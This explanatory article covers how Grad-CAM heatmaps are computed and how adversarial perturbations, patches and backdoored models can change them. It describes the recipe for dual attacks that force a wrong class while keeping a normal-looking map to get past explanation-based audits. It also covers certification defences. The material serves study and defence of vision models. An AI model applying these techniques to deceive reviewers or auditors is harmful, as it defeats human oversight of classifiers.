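# Can class activation heatmaps be manipulated? Adversarial perturbations, occlusion and the use of Grad-CAM in defence

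## How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap, and what it means to attack one

A class activation heatmap is a grid of scores laid over an image, usually coloured from blue to red. It marks the regions that an explanation method identifies as responsible for an image classifier's answer. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the highest scores in the heatmap for "dog" should fall on the dog. Engineers use these maps to work out why a classifier fails, and some security researchers use them to look for signs of tampering. The best-known way to make one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still lists it as a standard baseline.

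Grad-CAM can produce sensible heatmaps for ordinary photographs but worthless ones once an attacker has altered the image or the classifier. How far an attacker can manipulate a heatmap depends on the arithmetic used to compute it, which is short enough to do by hand.

### From pixels to a class

A digital colour image is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which transform this grid through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer holds many filters, each a small grid of adjustable numbers called weights. The layer slides each filter across its input, multiplying the weights by the numbers underneath and adding up the products. The sum is large wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. Repeating this at every position gives a new grid, the feature map, and each filter (or "channel") produces one. A function called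 ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, and the next layer takes the stack of feature maps as its input.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced feature maps back to the pixels that activated them, in a network trained on 1.3 million photographs. Second-layer maps responded to corners and edges, third-layer maps to textures such as mesh, fourth-layer maps to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to entire objects. The maps also shrink through the network, and a 224×224 image ends up as 256 maps of 6×6 cells. Each cell still corresponds to a region of the image, and the heatmap depends on that correspondence.

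After the last convolutional layer the network combines the feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}}$$

A class with a logit of 2, competing against a single other class with a logit of 0, gets a probability of about 88%.

Grad-CAM and attackers both need gradients. A gradient is the slope of an output with respect to a number inside the network, meaning how much the output would rise if that number rose a little. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the network makes fewer mistakes. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can give the slope of a logit with respect to each cell of a feature map, which Grad-CAM uses, or the slope with respect to each pixel, which an attacker uses.

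### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, the class activation map or CAM, from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM applies to networks with a particular ending. Global average pooling reduces each of the last feature maps to its mean, and a single linear layer then multiplies each mean by a class weight and adds up the results. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. With no constant (or "bias") term added, the logit is

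$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

Both operations are sums, so their order does not matter:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{M_c(i,j)}$$

The inner sum $M_c(i,j)$ gives one number per cell, and the grid of these numbers is the CAM. The logit is the average of the grid. Zhou and colleagues pool with a plain sum instead, which makes the logit the grid's total, but the factor $Z$ scales every cell equally and so doesn't change the heatmap's colours. The CAM is an unusually clean explanation because it divides the whole class score among locations.

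To use class activation mapping, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the final layers of standard networks with pooling and a linear layer, then retrain the networks. This lowered classification performance by 1–2% in most cases.

### The Grad-CAM formula

Selvaraju and colleagues got rid of that requirement by estimating the weights from gradients. For a chosen class, Grad-CAM computes the slope of the logit with respect to every cell of every feature map in the last convolutional layer. It averages the slopes over each feature map, which gives one weight per channel:

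$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU removes negative cells because they probably belong to other classes in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects, dropping the ReLU raised the error rate from about 60% to 75%.

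For VGG, a widely used network, the heatmap starts as a grid of only 14×14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of roughly 16×16 pixels in a 224×224 image. Software stretches the grid to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring cells, which is why the heatmap shows soft blobs. It also normalises the values, for instance by dividing by the largest one so that the peak is always the same red. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, instead divide by the total, so that the cells sum to one. Both methods remove the absolute strength of the evidence, so a faint map looks as vivid as a strong one.

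A tiny network shows all the steps. Suppose the last layer has two feature maps,

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}$$

and the class weights are 1 and 2. The means of the two maps are 1 and 0.5, so the logit is $1\times 1 + 2\times 0.5 = 2$. Raising any one cell of $A^1$ by a small amount raises the mean of $A^1$ by a quarter of that amount, and the logit by the same. Every slope for $A^1$ is therefore 0.25, and for $A^2$, whose class weight is twice as large, every slope is 0.5. Averaging identical slopes changes nothing, so the channel weights are 0.25 and 0.5, and

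$$L = 0.25\,A^1 + 0.5\,A^2 = \begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The weighted sum has no negative values, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. When the map is normalised to sum to one, the top-left cell has 75% of the evidence and the bottom-right has 25%. For the same network, CAM gives $\begin{bmatrix}6&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}$, which is the Grad-CAM map multiplied by four.

In a network with several layers after the last feature maps, the slopes differ from cell to cell and change with the input. The logit is then no longer the average of the map, and the channel weights are only a linear approximation to what the later layers do. Averaging the slopes also discards information about where in a feature map they were steep, so all the spatial detail in a Grad-CAM map comes from the activations.

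Many variants keep this skeleton. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and describe a common form, a weighted sum of feature maps usually followed by a ReLU, with most of the differences lying in the weights, the choice of layer and the way of testing the result. Three variants recur in the work on attacks:

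- Grad-CAM++, from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, weights the positive gradients cell by cell, so that several objects of one class all show up.
- Score-CAM, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, uses no gradients: it masks the image with each feature map in turn and takes the resulting class score as that map's weight.
- Eigen-CAM, from Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, takes the first principal component of the last layer's activations (the pattern that accounts for most of their variation) and ignores the class score altogether.

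### Occlusion sensitivity

A more direct way to find out which region mattered is to cover it up. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one photograph, the network predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the top prediction became "tennis ball", matching a ball elsewhere in the picture. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's prediction depended most on the wheel. Strong activation doesn't necessarily mean strong influence on the prediction, which is why CAM methods need class weights.

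Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for every position of the square, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The result also depends on the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried sizes from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and chose 35×35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. They treated occlusion as the reference for what a network responds to, and compared it with several kinds of heatmap over 2,510 images. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254, ahead of 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older pixel-level method. Perfect agreement would be 1, so 0.254 is still weak, and it was measured on images nobody had tampered with.

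### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually too slightly to notice, so that the network gives a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM. Let $J(x,y)$ be the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. FGSM moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

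$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

Such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. For a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$. A 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 input values, so with $\varepsilon = 0.007$ and weights of average size 0.01, the shift is more than 10, which is usually enough to change which logit is largest. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 was enough to change the classification made by GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, and it corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

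Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects itself after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t,y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted one, typically one in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. To push the image towards a particular wrong class, the attacker *lowers* the loss for that class instead. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They took this as evidence that other attacks based on gradients would seldom do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of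 Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). Nothing in the recipe ties it to class labels, either. An attacker who replaces $J$ with a measure of how far the heatmap is from some desired heatmap has a method for attacking explanations.

An adversarial patch gives up on being invisible. It is a small region with unrestricted pixel values, and the attacker can print it and stick it to things. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, optimised a patch $p$ to make a target class $\hat y$ as probable as possible on average over many images $x$, locations $l$ and transformations $t$ such as rotation and scaling:

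$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid \mathrm{paste}(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Because of the averaging, the patch is universal, meaning that its maker does not need to know which scene it will be placed in. VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the patch, printed as a sticker, beside the banana, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also worked far better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size.

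### What an attacker may want

Published attacks on heatmaps pursue three different goals, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about the others.

A class-preserving attack changes the heatmap without changing the predicted class. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, gives the example of a photograph that the network labels "dog" before and after an invisible change, with drastically different explanations. The attack targets the person who reads the map, such as a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, or an auditor who will reject a good classifier if its correct answers seem to depend on the background.

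Experiments of this kind are hard to interpret because the altered pixels may have moved the evidence the network relies on, in which case the new map is accurate. Subramanya and colleagues raise this objection and prefer to test with patches that change the predicted class. When only the patch has changed, the cause of the wrong answer must lie inside it, so a map that highlights another region is wrong.

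**New class, normal-looking map.** A dual attack changes the predicted class and controls the heatmap at the same time. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, state the goal as an optimisation problem. With $f$ for the classifier, $g$ for the explanation method, $c_t$ for the class the attacker wants and $m_t$ for the map the attacker wants, find an image $x'$ that minimises

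$$\ell_{\mathrm{class}}\big(f(x'),c_t\big) + \lambda\,\ell_{\mathrm{map}}\big(g(x'),m_t\big)$$

while staying within a small distance of the original. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the map counts relative to the class. An obvious choice for $m_t$ is the heatmap of the untouched image.

The second term conceals the attack. An ordinary adversarial example often produces a strange heatmap, and people who show heatmaps to human reviewers are counting on that. A wrong decision with a familiar heatmap gets past the reviewers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) found the same weakness outside images. Its attack forced a chosen wrong class while keeping the explanation consistent enough to pass an explanation-based audit. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that someone could use such attacks in medicine to falsify records and bill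 insurers.

In **model manipulation**, the attacker changes the network's weights or architecture to make its heatmaps misleading while preserving its accuracy. Training is expensive, and *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) points out that outsourcing it to other platforms has become common. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular mark in the image. In the variant the paper calls "red-herring explanations", the mark changes the prediction and also shifts the explanation elsewhere.

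A seller might also want to hide a flaw that Grad-CAM would otherwise reveal. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and its heatmaps fell on faces and hairstyles. The training photographs turned out to show mostly male doctors and female nurses, and balancing them raised accuracy on a fairer test from 82% to 90%. If someone had altered the network so that its heatmaps fell on stethoscopes, a buyer would not have seen this sign of gender bias.

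The goals also require different kinds of access. Attacks on the image usually assume a "white-box" attacker, who has full knowledge of the classifier and the explanation method. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an attacker who can only send queries can train a substitute model and attack that. Manipulating the model requires control over its weights, which every supplier has but most outsiders don't.

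### Measuring how far a heatmap has moved

Experiments need a number for "the map changed", and the usual choices can disagree badly. Take the map from the worked example and a second one with its two highlights swapped:

$$P=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.5\end{bmatrix}$$

Both add up to 2, so in that small network both are compatible with the same logit.

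| Measure | How it works | Result for P and Q |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union (IoU) | Keep the cells above a threshold in each map; divide the area of overlap by the combined area | 1 with the threshold at 15% of the peak, 0 at 50% |
| Pearson correlation | Do the values rise and fall together? Runs from −1 to 1 | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | The same, using only the order of the cells | 0.78 |
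| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Compare mean, contrast and pattern in small windows, then average; 1 means identical | 0.33, treating the map as one window and leaving out the small stabilising constants |
| Energy ratio | Share of one map's total intensity that falls inside a patch | 0.25 for P and 0.75 for Q, if the patch is the bottom-right cell |

A person would see that the peak has moved to the opposite corner. IoU shows either a complete change or none, depending on the threshold the experimenter picks; the 15% threshold is the one Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes. Rank correlation understates the change because the two empty cells rank last in both maps, and real heatmaps often have large empty areas.

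The energy ratio is a narrower measure of whether the heatmap reveals a patch, and it needs a baseline. Subramanya and colleagues used 64×64-pixel patches on 224×224 images, covering about 8.2% of each image, so a heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 8.2%. A ratio well above that means the heatmap highlights the patch, while a ratio well below it means the heatmap draws attention away from the pixels that caused the error.

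## Why the same prediction can come with a different heatmap

In a network that ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, the logit is the average of the CAM. The Grad-CAM weights are $w^c_k/Z$, so the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU is the CAM divided by $Z$. Its cells therefore add up to the logit, as 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2 in the worked example. If the linear layer also adds a bias $b_c$, the cells add up to $S_c-b_c$ instead. The logit fixes the total of the map but does not restrict how that total is spread over the cells.

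To see the consequence, swap the top-left and bottom-right cells in both feature maps of the example:

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{bmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad L = 0.25\,A^1+0.5\,A^2=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1.5\end{bmatrix}$$

The means are still 1 and 0.5, so the logit is still 2, but the heatmap is now the map $Q$ from the comparison of measures. The logits of the other classes depend on the same two means, so those logits and all the class probabilities also stay the same.

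Larger networks allow far more heatmaps for the same prediction. *Wise-SrNet* gives the example of a final layer with 2,048 feature maps of 7×7 cells, where pooling replaces the 49 values in each map with their mean. There are about $6\times10^{62}$ ways to reorder 49 cells, and applying any one of them to all 2,048 maps leaves every logit unchanged. We can also choose any non-negative numbers $p_{ij}$ that add up to one and spread each feature map's total over the grid in those proportions, so that $A^k_{ij} = Z\,\overline{A^k}\,p_{ij}$, where $\overline{A^k}$ is the mean of map $k$. The means stay the same and the Grad-CAM map becomes $(S_c-b_c)\,p_{ij}$. As long as $S_c-b_c$ is positive, the heatmap can show any picture that fits on a 7×7 grid while the prediction stays the same.

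All of these maps are correct about the last step of the computation. Draelos and Carin (2020) proved in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that on pooled networks, such as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, the last-layer Grad-CAM map coincides with CAM and with their own method, HiResCAM. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own slope instead of an average slope, so each cell shows exactly what it added to the logit. After the swap, the evidence is in the bottom-right cell, as the map shows.

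The same prediction can come with a different heatmap even when nobody has manipulated the image. If a dog moves from one corner of a photograph to another, the class should stay "dog" and the heatmap should follow the animal. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed global average pooling, lists robustness to such shifts among the method's advantages, because pooling "sums out the spatial information". This property becomes a problem if someone can move the activations while the dog stays where it is.

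### Which arrangements an image can reach

The swap above edits feature maps directly, but an attacker can usually edit only pixels. Because of the layers in between, there may be no small change to the image that produces the exact rearrangement, and perhaps no image at all that does.

One obstacle is that pooling removes less information about position than it seems to. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) placed a small photograph in one square of an otherwise black grid and trained a network to identify the square, using the pooling layer's output directly as the answer. Its accuracy was 100% on 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 grids. The network had learned channels that respond to particular positions, so the channel means revealed the location. When Islam and colleagues shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy on the 7×7 grid fell to 21.4%.

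They trained that network to report positions. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained to do this, but position can still affect their predictions. In the same paper, a standard ResNet-18 kept its predicted class for 87.4% of ImageNet photographs after a random shift of up to 16 pixels, so about one in eight changed class. Shifting the whole picture is the most natural way to rearrange the feature maps, and even that often changes the prediction.

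The arrangement of cells also matters to the convolutional layers before the pooling step. In *Analyzing the Dependency of ConvNets on Spatial Information*, Fan, Xian and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the positions within each feature map before each of the last 30% of a trained VGG-16's convolutional layers. Accuracy on a 100-class dataset fell from 74.10% to 23.49%. A network trained with the shuffling in place reached 74.07%, so the first network had learned to depend on layout but didn't need to. This test is harsher than the swap because it shuffled each channel separately, which also broke up features that belong together. It does show that cells can be rearranged without changing the prediction only after the last convolution.

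For networks without pooling, the argument fails even there. The original VGG passes its final feature maps to fully connected layers, in which every cell has its own weight. Suppose the small network had a single such layer, where the first map's weights were 0.4 in the top-left cell and 0.2 in the other three, and the second map's weights were all 0.5. The original activations give a logit of $0.4\times4 + 0.5\times1+0.5\times1 = 2.6$. After the swap the logit is $0.2\times4+0.5+0.5=1.8$, so the prediction may well change.

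Grad-CAM averages the four weights of the first map to 0.25, so it draws the same two heatmaps as before, each with a total of 2. This flaw led Draelos and Carin to propose HiResCAM, whose maps here add up to 2.6 and 1.8. Their guarantee covers networks with one fully connected layer at the end. VGG has several, and they know of no gradient-based method with a comparable guarantee for such networks.

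The permutation argument shows that a pooled classifier's output doesn't determine its heatmap. Whether an invisible change to the pixels can alter the heatmap without changing the output depends on the whole function from pixels to output.

### The curvature account

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, analysed that function for a simpler kind of heatmap, the plain gradient map, which gives each pixel the slope of the predicted class's output with respect to that pixel. In experiments described in the next section, they had altered such maps almost at will by making barely visible changes to the image, and they wanted to know why this was possible.

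An image with only two pixels can be plotted as a point on a flat map, with the pixel values as its coordinates. The network's output $g$ is the height of the ground at each point, and all images with the same output lie on one contour line. The gradient is an arrow that points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour, and its two components are the heatmap. If the arrow points due east, the heatmap highlights only the first pixel, and if it points due north, only the second.

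To change the heatmap without changing the output, an attacker has to move the image along a contour of constant output. If the contour is straight and the slope is even, the gradient is the same everywhere along it, so moving the image doesn't change the heatmap. If the contour bends, the gradient turns with it. On a circular contour of radius $r$, moving a quarter of the way round turns the gradient by 90 degrees. That distance is 15.7 when $r$ is 10, but only 0.0157 when $r$ is 0.01. The curvature of a circle is $1/r$, so the tighter the bend, the less the attacker has to change the image to change the heatmap.

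For real images the contour becomes a surface. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and the images with a given output form a surface with one dimension fewer. The arrow at right angles to it, scaled to length one, is the unit normal:

$$n(x) = \frac{\nabla g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert}$$

Scaling the arrow doesn't alter the relative importance of the pixels, so Dombrowski and colleagues treat $n$ as the heatmap.

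A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. On a cylinder of radius $r$, the normal keeps the same direction along the length but turns as you move around the circumference. The principal curvatures are the rates of bending along the surface's natural axes, which for the cylinder are 0 and $1/r$. A surface of 150,527 dimensions has 150,527 principal curvatures, and $\lambda_{\max}$ denotes the one with the largest absolute value anywhere in the region under study.

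The theorem also needs a smooth network. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, and the analysis replaces it with softplus, which rounds the corner off:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend and the closer the function comes to ReLU.

Theorem 1 then concerns two images $p$ and $q$ with exactly the same output, in a small neighbourhood where the surface is in one piece and the gradient is never shorter than some positive number $m$. Under these conditions,

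$$\lVert n(p)-n(q)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,q)\;\le\;\beta\,C\,d_g(p,q)$$

$d_g$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest route from $p$ to $q$ that stays on the surface. The constant $C$ depends on the network's weights and $m$.

The first inequality follows from walking along the contour, because at every step the arrow turns at most as fast as the sharpest bend allows. The second comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which measure how each pixel's slope changes when any pixel changes. The curvature of the surface is the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues bound the size of the Hessian by $\beta$ times a sum of products of the layers' weight norms, and dividing by $m$ gives $\beta C$.

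The surface within the neighbourhood must be in one piece, because otherwise there might be no route along it from one image to the other. The minimum gradient excludes flat ground, where the uphill direction is barely defined. Near the bottom of a round bowl, with $g=x_1^2+x_2^2$, the Hessian is the same everywhere, but the contours shrink to tiny circles, so the gradient can turn right round within a very short distance.

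### Corners, and what the bound is worth

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their contours consist of straight segments, where the curvature is zero, that meet at corners, where it is infinite. For example, let $g=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. The images $(0.001,\,0.999)$ and $(-0.001,\,1)$ both have an output of exactly 1. At the first image, both slopes are 1, so the two pixels get equal credit. At the second, the first pixel's slope is 0, so the second pixel gets all the credit.

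With softplus and $\beta=1$, the same step changes the first pixel's slope only from 0.50025 to 0.49975. With $\beta=10{,}000$, the slope falls from almost 1 to almost 0, as with ReLU. The theorem's bound likewise grows in proportion to $\beta$ and becomes infinite as $\beta$ does. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore propose computing the explanation with a small $\beta$ as a defence.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the change, so by itself it doesn't prove that any network is vulnerable. The limit is also very loose. Two arrows of length one can differ by at most 2, so the bound adds no information when $\beta C d_g$ exceeds 2. For a network with sixteen layers, weight norms of 10 each, and $\beta$ and $m$ both equal to 1, $C$ would be about $10^{32}$. The theorem is more useful for inferring curvature, because a successful attack over a short route is evidence that the surface curves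 strongly. For example, an attack that turns the arrow through a right angle changes $n$ by about 1.4. If the route along the surface had a length of 0.1, the curvature somewhere on it must have been at least 14.

The route along the contour between two images can be long even when the images look alike. Two points on opposite sides of a hairpin bend are close in a straight line but far apart along the contour, and their arrows point in nearly opposite directions. Dombrowski and colleagues give this as a second reason why near-identical images can have very different explanations.

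A follow-up makes the detour less important. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the output stay exactly constant. They write the change in the unscaled gradient as the Hessian added up along a path between the two images, which gives

$$\lVert\nabla g(x)-\nabla g(x')\rVert\le H^*\times(\text{length of the path})$$

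where $H^*$ is the largest size the Hessian reaches anywhere. Any path will do, including the straight line, so a network whose Hessian is small everywhere must give similar gradients to similar images, hairpin or no hairpin. They also extend their analysis to ReLU, treating its second derivative as an infinitely narrow spike of finite area. The gradient still jumps at a corner, but the weights limit the size of the jump.

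The Hessian's norm is an awkward measure of curvature, because multiplying a network's output by ten multiplies the norm by ten but leaves the normalised heatmap unchanged. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) therefore divide the Hessian's norm by the gradient's, much as the proof of Theorem 1 does. They show that this normalised curvature is at most a sum over the network's layers, with each layer's curvature weighted by the slopes of the layers beneath it. A deep network can thus be sharply curved even when each layer is only mildly curved, if the layers beneath are steep.

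### What carries over to Grad-CAM

Theorem 1 covers the normalised input gradient of a softplus network. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, which was also absent from the six explanation methods in the 2019 experiments. The difference is more than a gap in the proof, since in a pooled network the Grad-CAM weights $w^c_k/Z$ are constants that no change to the image can affect. When the image changes, the map for a given class changes by

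$$\Delta L_{ij}=\sum_k \frac{w^c_k}{Z}\,\Delta A^k_{ij}$$

before the final ReLU, and only the activations can move it. A plain gradient map consists of slopes, and slopes jump at the corners of a ReLU network. Activations are values, and values don't jump: as its input falls from 0.001 to −0.001, the output of a ReLU goes from 0.001 to 0 while its slope goes from 1 to 0. So the infinite curvature that makes gradient maps fragile has no direct effect on Grad-CAM in these networks. What counts is steepness, meaning how fast the last feature maps respond to the pixels.

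That isn't much comfort, because the same steepness lets ordinary adversarial examples change the class. To keep the logit constant, an attacker has to raise some cells of the map and lower others by the same total. To keep every probability constant, the attacker has to balance the changes for all classes at once, except that all the logits can shift by the same amount without changing the softmax output. Normalisation can also help the attacker. If the map is faint to begin with, rescaling the colours makes a small change in activations look large.

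In a network with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, the channel weights depend on the image as well:

$$\Delta L_{ij}=\sum_k\big(\alpha^c_k\,\Delta A^k_{ij}+\Delta\alpha^c_k\,A^k_{ij}+\Delta\alpha^c_k\,\Delta A^k_{ij}\big)$$

Grad-CAM's weights are averages of gradients, so they can jump when a ReLU in the later layers switches on or off. Here again, the curvature of the class score matters as well as its steepness.

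Gu, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping*, compute a radius within which no perturbation can change the set of the $k$ brightest cells in a CAM. They bound every activation in the last layer over all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than $\delta$. Because the class weights are fixed, these bounds give a lowest and highest possible value for each cell of the map. If the lowest value among the top $k$ cells is at least as large as the highest value among the rest, the set can't change.

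In the two-map example, suppose that no activation can move by more than $\eta$. Each cell of the Grad-CAM map then moves by at most $0.75\eta$. The brightest cell is certain to stay brightest as long as $1.5-0.75\eta\ge0.5+0.75\eta$, so $\eta$ may be as large as two thirds. A second theorem by Gu and colleagues expresses the same idea as a ratio, dividing the gap between a top cell and a lower one by the fastest rate at which the gap can close:

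$$r=\min_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{top}\,k,\;\;p\,\notin\,\mathrm{top}\,k}\frac{M(i)-M(p)}{\mathrm{Lip}_{ip}}$$

Here $M$ is the CAM, and the Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}_{ip}$ bounds how steeply the difference between the two cells can change near the image. No second derivative appears in it.

They tested the first method on 48×48 images of German traffic signs, with a network of four convolutional layers and $k=15$. For one "no entry" sign, the certified radius was 0.0009. An attack with a radius of 0.002 displaced one of the 15 brightest cells, and one with a radius of 0.07 displaced 12. Across 200 signs from two classes, the smallest perturbation the attack needed was typically about five times the certified radius (medians of 4.7 and 5.0, after leaving out nine signs with ratios above 20). The true limit for each sign lies between its certified radius and the smallest perturbation the attack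 needed.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, so for that sign the certificate doesn't rule out any change that an attacker could save to such a file. The certified radii were also almost always smaller than those for the predicted class. Gu and colleagues take this to suggest that keeping the map stable is harder than keeping the class stable, but comparing two lower bounds can't establish that. The method takes about a minute per image and works well only on small networks.

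Gu and colleagues list Grad-CAM among the methods they have not addressed. But their network ends in global average pooling, and Draelos and Carin proved that the last-layer Grad-CAM map of such a network equals its CAM up to a constant factor. Both maps rank the highlighted cells in the same order, so the certificate also holds for Grad-CAM on that network, though it doesn't extend to VGG.

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee for any network and any heatmap method, but their method changes the heatmap. They make 100 copies of an image with random noise added, compute a map for each, and mark the top $K$% of pixels in each map. A pixel is certified if a statistical test on these 100 samples indicates that it would be consistently marked, or consistently unmarked, in more than 75% of noisy copies. The guarantee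 applies to the resulting black-and-white map, and the raw Grad-CAM map can still change.

On 100 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-18, most methods based on slopes at the pixels, including the plain gradient, had close to 0% of their pixels certified. Final-layer maps, including Grad-CAM's, did much better, which fits the contrast between slopes and activations. But a stable map can still be inaccurate. Plain gradients taken at the final layer had some of the highest certification rates because they formed an almost constant grid-like pattern, but that pattern was no better than chance at locating the right object.

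The certified radius in these tests was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between two images over all 150,528 pixel values, each scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker can reach that limit by changing about 650 values by a single 8-bit step each. Changing every value by one step, which nobody would notice, moves the image about fifteen times the certified radius.

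## Perturbations that redraw the heatmap and keep the class

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave the class-preserving attack its usual form. For an image $x$ and an explanation method $I$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted class}$$

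$D$ measures how much two maps differ, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. Later attacks use a different $D$, keep the class fixed in another way, or target another kind of map. The kind of map matters because neither of the two papers that later work usually cites for this result tested Grad-CAM.

### Scrambling pixel-level maps

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked three methods that score every pixel: plain gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. DeepLIFT passes scores backwards through the network based on how much each activation differs from its value on a reference image. They scaled every map to sum to one, so an attack could not succeed just by making the map fainter.

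They tried three versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the total score of the pixels that were originally brightest. The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the score inside a region the attacker has picked. Each attack takes 300 small steps, much like PGD. $D$ does not include the class. Instead, the algorithm returns the intermediate image with the largest map change among those that kept the original prediction.

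The main experiment used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. In the illustrated attacks, no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class never changed, and the confidence hardly changed. The top-k and mass-centre attacks both disturbed the maps far more than random noise of the same size. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to attack. In one targeted example, the network labelled a photograph "trailer truck" before and after the attack, while the focus of all three maps moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues give no averages for targeted attacks because each image needs its own target region.

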